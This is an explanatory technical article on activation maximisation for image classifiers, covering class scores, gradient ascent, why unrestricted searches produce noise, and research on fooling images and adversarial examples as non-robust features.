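# Activation maximisation for class images in image classifiers, and penalties on distance from real data

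## Image classifiers, class scores and class images

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network. A researcher starts from random noise or a blank picture and changes it step by step until one chosen unit of the network responds as strongly as possible. In an image classifier, which sorts pictures into classes such as "goldfish" or "lawn mower", that unit is often the one that produces the score for a class. The result is then a class image, a synthetic picture meant to represent the class as the network has learned it. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made such images for classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and were the first to do so as far as they knew. They used a method that Erhan, Bengio and colleagues had introduced in 2009 for other kinds of network.

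An unrestricted search for an image that maximises a class score usually produces patterns that nobody recognises, so many later methods keep the search near real photographs, often by penalising distance from them. This section starts with what a classifier computes, because that helps explain what such a penalty can and cannot achieve.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. Many classifiers take pictures 224 pixels wide and 224 high, so one picture is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and places. A classifier for it is a function that turns 150,528 numbers into 1,000:

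$$S(x) = \big(S_1(x), S_2(x), \dots, S_{1000}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture and $S_c(x)$ is the class score of class $c$, also called a logit. After training, the function is fixed, so the same picture always produces the same scores.

The function is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of neurons. A neuron performs a simple computation on the outputs of the previous layer, such as a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear step (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). The nonlinear step often replaces negative sums with zero. The result of the whole computation is the neuron's activation. Training determines the weights in these sums, and a modern classifier has millions of them.

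The features of a picture are the activations it causes in the classifier's internal layers. The sixth layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier used in much of the early work, produces 4,096 features for each picture. Many writers use "neuron", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, including Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. It is clearer to use "neuron" for the part of the network and "feature" for the number a picture produces there. The phrase "learned features", however, refers to the visual patterns those activations respond to, such as an edge at some angle, a patch of fur or an eye.

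The last layer of CaffeNet has 1,000 class neurons, one for each class, and the activation of a class neuron is its class score. The goldfish score, for example, is a weighted sum of the features in the layer below, and each feature raises or lowers it depending on the sign of its weight. The sum has no fixed upper limit, which matters when the goal is to make it as large as possible.

### From scores to probabilities

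A score of 12 for goldfish means little on its own. To get probabilities, a classifier applies the softmax function, which raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the probabilities.

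Suppose a classifier had only three classes and gave a picture scores of 5 for goldfish, 3 for tench (a yellow-brown freshwater fish) and 2 for lionfish. The probability of goldfish would be about 84%. If a change to the picture lowered the tench and lionfish scores to zero and left the goldfish score at 5, the probability of goldfish would rise to about 99%. It would rise only because the picture looked less like the other two fish, since the picture would contain no more evidence of a goldfish than before.

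For this reason Simonyan and colleagues raised the class score rather than the probability. They also tried raising the probability, but the resulting images looked worse. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article on making such images, reports the same difference in quality but presents the cause as less certain, suggesting that softmax may simply make the search harder. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that an image made to raise the score of "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score of "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, so hartebeest may not score highest. Raising the probability guards against this. A very high class score therefore does not guarantee a confident classification, although in practice the two often occur together.

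### What training fits

Training sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with labels that people have approved. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists 1,281,167 training photographs, a further 50,000 for validation (checking the network on photographs outside the training set) and 100,000 for testing. Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, write the standard training cost as

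$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + R(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_i$ is a training photograph, $y_i$ its label, $y_\theta(x_i)$ the network's prediction, and $\ell$ a measure of how far the prediction is from the label. The last term, $R$, depends on the weights alone and typically keeps them small. Training lowers $F$.

This formula lacks two things. The first is a term for the reasons behind a prediction. If a weighted sum that responds to fingers separates the tench photographs from the rest, it lowers the loss just as well as one that responds to fins. *Summit* (2019), which describes a system for mapping the features behind each class, reports that detectors for parts of people contributed to the tench class of one ImageNet classifier. Most of the tench photographs showed a person holding up a caught fish. Lionfish have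 venomous spines, and people seldom hold them. For that class, the system found a striped body with long, thin quills, in water.

The formula also has no term for pictures outside the training set. With 256 possible values for each of the 150,528 numbers, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. The training set contains a little over a million. A trained network usually does well on new photographs that resemble the training photographs. The network that Simonyan and colleagues used ranked the true class among its five highest scores for about 82% of validation photographs. But the function also assigns 1,000 scores to every other picture, including static, and training never checked those scores. The network's design and the $R$ term limit them only indirectly. Activation maximisation can produce pictures of this unchecked kind.

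A classifier's answer on a training photograph counts as right if it matches the label, but the labels have faults. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), ImageNet's makers gathered pictures from the web under a search term. Paid workers then confirmed whether the named object was present, without seeing any alternative names. The paper estimates that between 15% and 21% of validation photographs show objects from more than one ImageNet class. The class "tiger cat", defined as a striped domestic cat, also contains many photographs of tigers. A separate model labelled 23.8% of the class's training photographs as tigers, which the paper takes as an estimate of the true share. A class image for "tiger cat" with a tiger's face in it would therefore accurately reflect what the network was trained to fit, even if it looked wrong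 to someone who knew only the class name.

### The class image and three other kinds of picture

In its barest form a class image is a solution to

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} S_c(x)$$

that is, a picture $x^*$ whose score for class $c$ is as high as the search can make it while the weights stay fixed. Almost every practical method adds some restriction on $x$. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, build a restriction into the definition itself: their "prototype" must drive the class score as high as possible and also cause internal activations close to those that natural images cause. Montavon and colleagues use "prototype" more loosely, for any input that makes an abstract class visible to a person. Other writers speak of "preferred stimuli", a term from neuroscience, where experimenters showed an animal many pictures while recording from a single brain cell.

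A class image is easy to confuse with other pictures that turn up in the same discussions. Goldfish makes a convenient test case.

To retrieve photographs, a researcher runs the classifier over a large collection and keeps those with the highest goldfish scores, often the top nine. These photographs are real, so such inputs can certainly occur in use. The researcher can also look at photographs with middling and low scores, whereas activation maximisation tends to return one extreme example.

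A **heat map** shows which parts of a single photograph, say of a goldfish in a bowl, matter to the goldfish score. Simonyan and colleagues compute one version, the saliency map, by taking the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel and colouring each pixel by the size of the result. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. Montavon and colleagues warn that this shows what would make the picture more or less of a goldfish, which can differ from what makes it a goldfish. Both kinds of explanation apply only to that one photograph, so a bright patch on the glass bowl would not establish that bowls matter across the class.

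An image generator trained to imitate photographs can produce a convincing goldfish without using a classifier. The picture reflects what goldfish photographs look like, so someone studying a particular classifier learns nothing from it. Some methods combine a generator with a classifier by searching the pictures the generator can make for one with a high class score. The result still counts as a class image because the classifier's score determines which picture is chosen, but the generator strongly affects how it looks.

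A class image shows what visual content raises a network's score for a whole class, such as goldfish. Kıral and colleagues used a closely related method, which draws many samples instead of climbing to a single maximum, to generate pictures that ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, labels as goldfish. They worked through an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them, to keep the results plausible. The pictures were mostly orange regions, often with a small dark spot like an eye. This suggested that the classifier relied heavily on colour, so they altered the colours of real validation photographs. Converting the photographs to greyscale hurt recognition of goldfish but not of zebras, while swapping the green and blue channels had little effect on recognition of goldfish. Using generated pictures to form a hypothesis and real photographs to test it seems the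 right approach.

### Why synthesise a picture at all

The standard reason for making a class image, even when real and varied photographs can be retrieved, is that it helps show what the network responds to. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the example of a lawn mower in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Suppose the photographs with the highest lawn mower scores all show a mower on grass. The network may respond to the mower, the grass or both, and the photographs cannot show which, because mowers and grass nearly always appear together. A search that starts from noise has no grass at first, so if grass appears in the finished class image, the most likely reason is that adding it raised the score. *Feature Visualization* makes the general point that optimisation separates the things that cause a response from the things that merely accompany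 the causes.

Retrieval also needs a collection similar to the training photographs, which whoever is examining the network may not have. *ProDG* (2026) argues that in healthcare, privacy rules can make the original data unavailable, and proposes generating prototypes from the frozen network's weights alone. Even a large collection may lack the most informative picture, such as a mower on a bare concrete floor.

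The lawn mower argument is sound within its limits, but how much people gain from synthetic images in practice is less clear. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* describes an experiment in which people judged which of two square patches, laid over a photograph, would change a unit's activation more. They were right 60% of the time with no aid and 67% with synthetic images. Other aids, including photographs from the dataset, brought them to between 66% and 67%, so synthetic images gave no measurable advantage over those aids on this task.

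The argument also depends on where the grass came from. A distance penalty is a cost that grows as the picture, or the features it causes, move away from real photographs, so it pulls the search towards real data. (Some researchers use a term with the opposite sign to push a picture away from a reference image and get variety.) Pulling the picture towards photographs of lawn mowers also pulls it towards grass. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar worry, that restrictions researchers design by hand may bring in biases from outside the network. Weakening the penalty may leave the class image unreadable, but a strong penalty may produce grass whether or not the network responds to it.

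## Making a class image by gradient ascent

Once every pixel value is limited to the range from 0 to 1, the search for a class image becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} S_c(x; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights and $n$ for the number of pixel values, usually 150,528. No formula gives the solution, and nobody could try every picture. Researchers therefore start from some picture and improve it a little at a time. The usual method is gradient ascent, which works because it is cheap to calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel.

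### The steps of the search

We can work through gradient ascent by hand on a very small network. Suppose a picture has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The network has one internal neuron, which computes $h = \max(0,\, 2a - b)$, and the class score is $S = 3h$. The score is high when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark.

The starting picture has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$. The forward pass runs this picture through the network and gives $h = 0.8$ and $S = 2.4$.

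The next step is to compute the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each pixel value. A small increase in $a$ raises $h$ by twice as much and $S$ by six times as much, so the rate for $a$ is 6. For $b$ it is −3. Backpropagation computes these rates by working backwards from the score to the pixels, multiplying the rates layer by layer. Training uses the same calculation to find out how to change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. In a full-sized network, one backward pass gives all 150,528 rates and takes only a few times as much computation as a forward pass. Estimating the rates by changing each pixel value separately would take more than 150,000 forward passes.

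The search then adds a fraction of the gradient to the picture. With a step size of 0.05, $a$ rises by 0.30 to 0.80 and $b$ falls by 0.15 to 0.05, so the score rises to 4.65. A second step would take $a$ to 1.10 and $b$ to −0.10. These are not valid pixel values, so the search clips them to 1 and 0. This raises the score to 6, the highest any valid picture can get from this network.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

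```
given: a network with fixed weights, a class c,
       a step size r, a number of steps T

x = random picture, every value between 0 and 1
repeat T times:
    s = class score of x for class c        (forward pass)
    g = gradient of s with respect to x     (backward pass)
    x = x + r * g                           (step uphill)
    x = clip(x, 0, 1)                       (valid pixel values)
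return x
```

Tagade and Rumbelow start from a 224 × 224 colour picture of random values between 0 and 1 and take 512 steps at a step size (learning rate) of 0.05. They use Adam, a variant of the gradient method that scales each pixel's step by the typical size of that pixel's recent gradients. In the two-pixel network, the first Adam step would move both pixels by 0.05, even though the score is twice as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$. A pixel that kept moving in one direction at that rate would cross the whole range in about 20 steps, so 512 steps leave plenty of room for changes of direction. Adam conventionally lowers a quantity, so Tagade and Rumbelow have it lower the negative of the class score, which raises the score. Their full method also evens out the scores of all classes before the ascent begins and restricts the picture in ways that the bare loop does not.

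Most methods stop after a set number of steps, which varies a good deal. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which studies networks that classify images of tissue, uses 8,192, by which point the search had consistently converged. Another option is to stop when the score passes a chosen threshold or barely rises.

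The image changes gradually during the search. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows three stages of a search for a feature linked to golf balls. The first is random noise, the second contains circular shapes, and the last has objects with the texture of a golf ball. The search penalised large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which helps keep the final image from being noise too.

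### From hidden units to classes

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation for hidden units, the neurons between a network's input and its output. A first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so researchers could already draw its weights as a picture to see which pattern activates it most, among patterns of the same overall size. Gradient ascent offered a way to find such a pattern for deeper neurons, whose weights can't be drawn this way.

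They trained their networks without labels on handwritten digits and small patches of natural photographs. Each search started from random values between 0 and 1. After every step, they rescaled the picture so that its length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the dataset's average. For digits, keeping the pixel values between 0 and 1 gave worse results, so clipping is not essential to the method, though it makes sense when the result should be a picture that a camera could have taken.

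To check that the patterns were specific, they fed each unit's best pattern back into the network and recorded how all the units responded. For the most part, each pattern strongly activated only its own unit.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to classes four years later. A network trained without labels has no neuron known in advance to stand for "goldfish", and earlier researchers had needed a separate set of labelled pictures to find the neuron that came closest. A classifier trained on labels has a class neuron for every class, so it is clear which one to maximise. Simonyan and colleagues looked for

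$$\arg\max_{I}\; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where $I$ is the picture, $\lVert I \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of its squared pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how much that sum counts against the score. They started from a picture of all zeros. Since their network had learned from pictures centred on zero, a zero stood for the average training picture and not for black, and they added the average back at the end.

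### Why most methods raise the score

As the goldfish example showed, a class can become more probable merely because the scores of other classes fall. This can raise the probability just as much as a higher score for the class itself. Take three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of the first is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.665$$

Suppose the class of interest has a score of 2 and the other two classes have scores of 1 and 0. Raising the first score to 3 increases the class's probability to 0.844. Lowering the other two scores by 1 gives the same probability, with no added evidence for the class. A real classifier may have 999 other scores to lower, and some may be easier to change than the score of interest. Zhu and Cangelosi give essentially this reason for working with scores.

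The choice between scores and probabilities also affects heat maps. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compared the parts of a photograph that mattered for its three highest-scoring classes. When the classes were alike, such as several breeds of dog, the maps for their scores looked very similar, while the maps for their probabilities looked rather different. A score reflects the evidence for one class alone, so features that all dogs share count fully. A probability also depends on what separates one breed from another, so it is the better target for look-alike classes such as the hartebeest and the impala.

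The rival explanation for the poorer images, that softmax makes the search harder, rests on the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

The bracket pushes the picture towards class $c$ and away from the classes that currently have high probabilities. The factor $P_c$ in front makes the gradient small when the class is unlikely. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, random noise might give the target class a probability of around 0.001, so the search would start with very small steps. The gradient also shrinks near the end, because the two terms in the bracket almost cancel when $P_c$ is close to 1.

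Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor in front of the bracket. Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well, and they suggest that the poor images may have come from problems with the search rather than the influence of other classes. Montavon and colleagues use the log-probability in their basic definition of activation maximisation. However, *Feature Visualization* tried a reformulation meant to make the probability easier to optimise, and it seemed no better than the raw probability. Adam should also compensate for much of the small factor, since it enlarges steps where gradients are small. The cause of the poor images therefore remains unsettled, but the raw score is a safe default in practice. It also gave the most coherent and recognisable images for the tissue classifiers.

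### One result among many

In the two-pixel network, a search that starts from $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.6$ never changes the picture, even though a picture with a score of 6 exists. The sum $2a - b$ is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. It still outputs zero after any small change to either pixel, so the gradient is zero.

A real network has so many neurons that the search rarely stalls completely like this, but the result still depends on where the search starts. The problem is non-convex, so the score can have many separate peaks across the space of possible images. Gradient ascent moves uphill from its starting point and may stop at a low peak even when a much higher one exists.

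It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern and nearly the same activation. This held for digits and for 12 × 12 pixel patches of photographs, but with 20 × 20 patches the searches no longer converged on a single pattern. They suspected that the larger patches were too varied.

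Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often end in similar images for ImageNet classifiers as well, although by that reasoning full-sized photographs should give very different results from one start to the next. This may be because random starts are all static, and so not very different from each other. Some researchers have sorted the training photographs of a class into groups and started from the average picture of each group, hoping to bring out different forms of the class. *Feature Visualization* describes the success of this approach as limited. Still, agreement between random starts is weak evidence that a network recognises only one form of a class. A network that recognises dogs from close-ups of faces and from full side views may yield the same kind of dog image every time.

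A very large step can jump past a peak, because the gradient describes the score accurately only near the current picture. If the steps are very small, the ascent may run out of its allotted steps before reaching a peak. Erhan and colleagues found that the same step size worked best for all units in a layer, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, networks of different designs, and especially of different depths, often need different settings.

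Zhu and Cangelosi made class images for three convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and one vision transformer, which relates all patches of the picture to each other. For the ladybug class, all four networks produced red and black spotted patterns. MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat the object several times, while the transformer's images were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute these differences to the networks' designs, which may well be right. But every search ran for 1,000 steps, and they also note that the search gets harder in large transformers, so some of the blur could come from stopping the search too early.

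The way a program stores the image also affects the result. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. *Feature Visualization* recommends working with waves and explains that this leaves the peaks where they are but changes which direction is steepest, so the search may climb a different peak. Tagade and Rumbelow tried it but went back to pixels because they found the resulting images less representative of the class.

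### What "maximum" means

If the two-pixel search ran without clipping, every step would add 2.25 to the score and it would never stop rising. Doubling both pixels doubles the score, and multiplying them by a million multiplies the score by a million. Montavon and colleagues note that the same property holds for deep networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero and add no constants:

$$S_c(t\,x) = t\,S_c(x) \quad \text{for } t \ge 0$$

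If even one picture has a positive score in such a network, the score has no maximum. Most real classifiers add constants, called biases, but these matter less as the pixel values grow. Any maximum therefore comes from a limit the researcher sets.

Restricting pixels to the range from 0 to 1 guarantees that a highest score exists. However, gradient ascent provides no way to check whether an image has that score, and it returns the image it has reached when it stops.

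With a penalty like that of Simonyan and colleagues, the limit on the class score depends on $\lambda$. In the two-pixel network without clipping, the picture that maximises $S - \lambda(a^2 + b^2)$ has a score of $22.5/\lambda$, which is 2.25 for $\lambda = 10$ and 4.5 for $\lambda = 5$. The network is identical in both cases, so a class score is hard to interpret without the penalty strength.

Some objectives have an upper limit. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses activation maximisation to examine directions in a network's activations that are supposed to represent concepts such as "boat". Its objective measures how closely the activations align with a direction and divides out their overall size, so scaling up all the activations doesn't increase it.

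Probability has a ceiling too, which can hide changes in the score. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked both quantities in photographs that an attacker alters step by step to change the classifier's answer. After the probability of the new class reached its limit, the score kept rising with further steps. Two class images with probabilities of practically 100% can therefore have very different scores.

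Comparison with real photographs better shows how extreme a result is. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran gradient ascent on a model that predicts brain activity from pictures. For a brain region that responds to faces, their images produced a predicted response about four times as high as a natural photograph of a face did. They regard such images as exaggerated stimuli, not typical examples, and a class image with an unusually high score should probably be read the same way.

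### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The basic loop is still in regular use, largely because it needs only a network through which one can compute gradients. Besides the work on tissue images, *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it to MicrobiaNet, a network that classifies images by how many bacterial colonies they contain. The search starts from a 128 × 128 pixel noise image and maximises the activation of the network's internal filters.

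Much recent work maximises features that a second network has extracted. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a layer's activations using features, only a few of which are strongly active at a time, and then maximised single features. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does the same for a network trained on images of patients' neurons. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate pictures. It searches over a compressed code for the picture because working back to the pixels was roughly ten times slower.

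Neuroscientists also use the method. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) links a vision network to recordings of human brain activity and generates images meant to excite a chosen brain region or a single voxel, the smallest unit of volume in a brain scan.

Few of these projects run the basic loop without changes. *Probing the Probes* reports that maximising its objective alone often produced fine, high-frequency artefacts, so its search also applies a random transformation to the image after every step. The resulting images differed somewhat depending on how the concept's direction was found. Directions found from whole labelled pictures produced boat images with more water and horse images with more grass or hay than directions found from the outlined objects alone.

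## Why an unrestricted search produces noise

Run on a standard ImageNet classifier with no restriction beyond valid pixel values, gradient ascent usually ends in something close to static, and the classifier gives that static a very high score for the chosen class. The common explanation is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training fixes the class scores only on and near real photographs.
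2. Almost all possible images are far from any real photograph.
3. The search goes wherever the class score is highest.
4. Therefore the search leaves the region of real photographs.

The argument is roughly right, though each premise needs some correction. It also doesn't establish what the noise is. The noise may be an accident of how the network responds to images unlike its training data, or it may contain patterns that the network uses on real photographs but people cannot see. In the second case, a penalty that removes the noise could also remove those patterns.

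### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that training does not determine the scores of images far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studied networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. An input that moves outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. There the gaps between the scores almost always keep growing, so the probability of one class approaches 1. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that images cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence this way, because pixel values have limits. But Hein and colleagues also trained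 networks to give low confidence far from the data, without increasing their test error on ordinary images. Since confidence far from the data can change so much without increasing that error, ordinary training cannot have determined it.

According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without changing its training loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same amount to every class score and let that amount vary from picture to picture. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The altered network would classify every picture exactly as before, but its class scores could rise fastest in almost any direction. This is a slight problem for activation maximisation, which usually maximises the score rather than the probability.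 Ordinary training probably does not produce such a network, but the loss does not prevent it.

The claim that real photographs are rare hardly needs defending, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, put numbers on it. They started from uniform random noise, climbed the log-probability of a class, and stopped as soon as the probability passed a threshold (80% for ImageNet). They then asked in how many independent directions the resulting images varied, using a quantity called the participation ratio:

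$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along direction $j$ (not the penalty strength). If all the variance lies along one direction, $d$ is 1, and if it is equal in every direction, $d$ is the number of pixel values. For real photographs of one ImageNet class, $d$ was about 20. For the images that a standard ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a class, it was above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528. The result was similar for CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions, and $d$ was no lower for a caption made of random letters.

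The searches started from noise that already varied in every direction, so if they stopped after a short move, the final images kept most of that variation. The result is therefore better evidence that almost any noise image is close to one that the classifier confidently labels "cat" than that such images fill most of image space. The first, weaker claim is enough for the argument.

A likely reason an unrestricted search produces noise is that high scores are available a short distance from almost any starting picture, in directions that look like noise to us, and nothing in the search favours directions that look like objects. The search doesn't necessarily reach the highest score, because gradient ascent climbs whatever slope it starts on. A search that starts from static doesn't leave the region of real photographs, because it was never in it, and one that starts from a photograph may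 barely seem to move. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that searches on standard networks often gave pictures that still looked like their starting point, although the activation they were maximising had become large.

### How tiny changes add up

Why should the distance be so short? *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives an answer based on the simplest possible classifier, one whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixels:

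$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Let $n$ be 150,528, and let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. Now change every pixel by 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and very hard to see. If each pixel moves in the helpful direction (up where its weight is positive, down where it is negative), every pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score. The total is

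$$150{,}528 \times 0.0001 \approx 15$$

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of pixels:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.0001 \approx 0.04$$

So the helpful change moves the score almost 400 times as far as a random change of the same size. A gain of 15 would raise the class's probability from 0.1% to about 99.97% if the other scores stayed the same.

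If drawing a visible goldfish changes 30,000 pixels by 0.5 each, and the changes agree with the signs of the weights 52% of the time, the net gain is 4% of 30,000 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 6. The invisible change gains much more with a total movement of 3.9 (the square root of the summed squared changes), whereas two random pictures of this size lie about 158 apart.

The change that raises the class score copies the sign of the weight at each pixel, so it looks like static unless neighbouring weights tend to have the same sign. The same arithmetic explains why ordinary camera noise rarely disrupts a classifier, since that noise is unrelated to the weights.

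Real networks, however, are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where a network switches from one linear region to another along a line between a picture and its altered version. Lines to altered pictures that fooled the network crossed significantly more boundaries than random lines did. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks in many small steps work better than a single large step, which would be odd if the score were linear. The sum above therefore describes one very small step better than a whole search. But gradient ascent recomputes the slope after every step, so small gains can still add up as the picture passes from region to region.

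### Images that fool classifiers

The best-known demonstration is in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made unrecognisable images in three ways, using a version of AlexNet (an early ImageNet classifier) and LeNet (a small classifier for handwritten digits).

Two of the methods were evolutionary and used no gradients. A program kept the best image found so far for each class, picked one at random, altered it at random, and saved the new version for any class where it beat the current best. In the direct version, the program altered individual pixel values. For digits, it took fewer than 50 rounds to produce static that LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence. It did much worse on ImageNet, where the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though images for 45 classes did reach 99%. This fits the arithmetic,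 because random changes rarely line up with the weights.

In the indirect version, the program evolved a small formula that computes the colour of each pixel from its position. Such formulas tend to produce symmetrical, repeating patterns. After 5,000 rounds, the classifier's median confidence on ImageNet reached 88.11%, similar to its confidence on natural photographs. The third method, gradient ascent on the class probability, started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and continued until the confidence was 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable.

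Many of the patterned images made some sense once one knew the label, though nobody would have named the objects without it. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images also repeated one element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the search only has to produce the features that distinguish a class from the others, and that overall structure has little effect on the network's classification.

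One explanation is that a classifier has to divide all of image space between its classes, so the region assigned to "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part that starfish photographs occupy. The classifier gives high confidence to an image deep inside that region, even if it is far from any of the photographs.

Two of their follow-up experiments complicate this. First, they showed the fooling images to another network with the same design and training but different random starting weights. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible classes, the second network chose the same class for about 64% of the images, although both networks were at least 99% confident for only about 6%. If the images worked purely by accident, the networks should not agree this often. Second, they retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help. For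 ImageNet, retraining cut the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable formula-made pictures into the extra class, so it seems to have learned what such pictures look like in general, which is narrower than learning to distrust everything unlike a photograph.

### Patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see

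*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that much of what looks like noise is real evidence. The paper studied adversarial examples, which are photographs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. It calls a pattern "useful" if the pattern correlates with the true label across the dataset, and "robust" if it still does so after an opponent makes the worst small change to each picture. Some patterns might be useful but not robust, and standard training would pick these up just as it picked up the fingers in the tench photographs.

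In the main experiment, the researchers took a training photograph, say of a dog, and changed it very slightly until a standard model classified it as a cat. They then labelled the altered photograph "cat". After they had done this to the whole training set, nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

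The new network did rather well on real cats, though it should have learned nothing useful about them if the tiny changes were accidents of the first classifier. In one version the new label was random, and in the other it depended on the original class, so that all dogs, for instance, became cats. The second version is the harder test, because the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer.

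| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new label fixed by old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains very small pictures in ten classes of equal size, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet merges some ImageNet classes into nine broad groups. Its results are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 merged classes are dogs.

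In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal Distill, Goh (2019) suspected that the tiny changes also carried faint traces of visible patterns. To test this, Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures using only provably robust patterns. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so visible patterns account for a fair part of that result. With fixed labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result looks sound.

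In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that the other kind of noise, which fools one network but rarely others, also exists. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still classified the images correctly. These changes fooled the first network about 99% of the time but a freshly trained one less than 2% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, a network trained on the relabelled images scored under 3% on ordinary photographs. Standard changes gave 23.7% or 33.2% in the same set-up, depending on how Nakkiran measured their size.

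Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which the task is to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, and no subtle pattern helps predict the answer. When 10% of the training labels were wrong and the network trained until it had memorised them, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip nearly every answer. A simple classifier for the same problem can withstand changes of up to 0.9.

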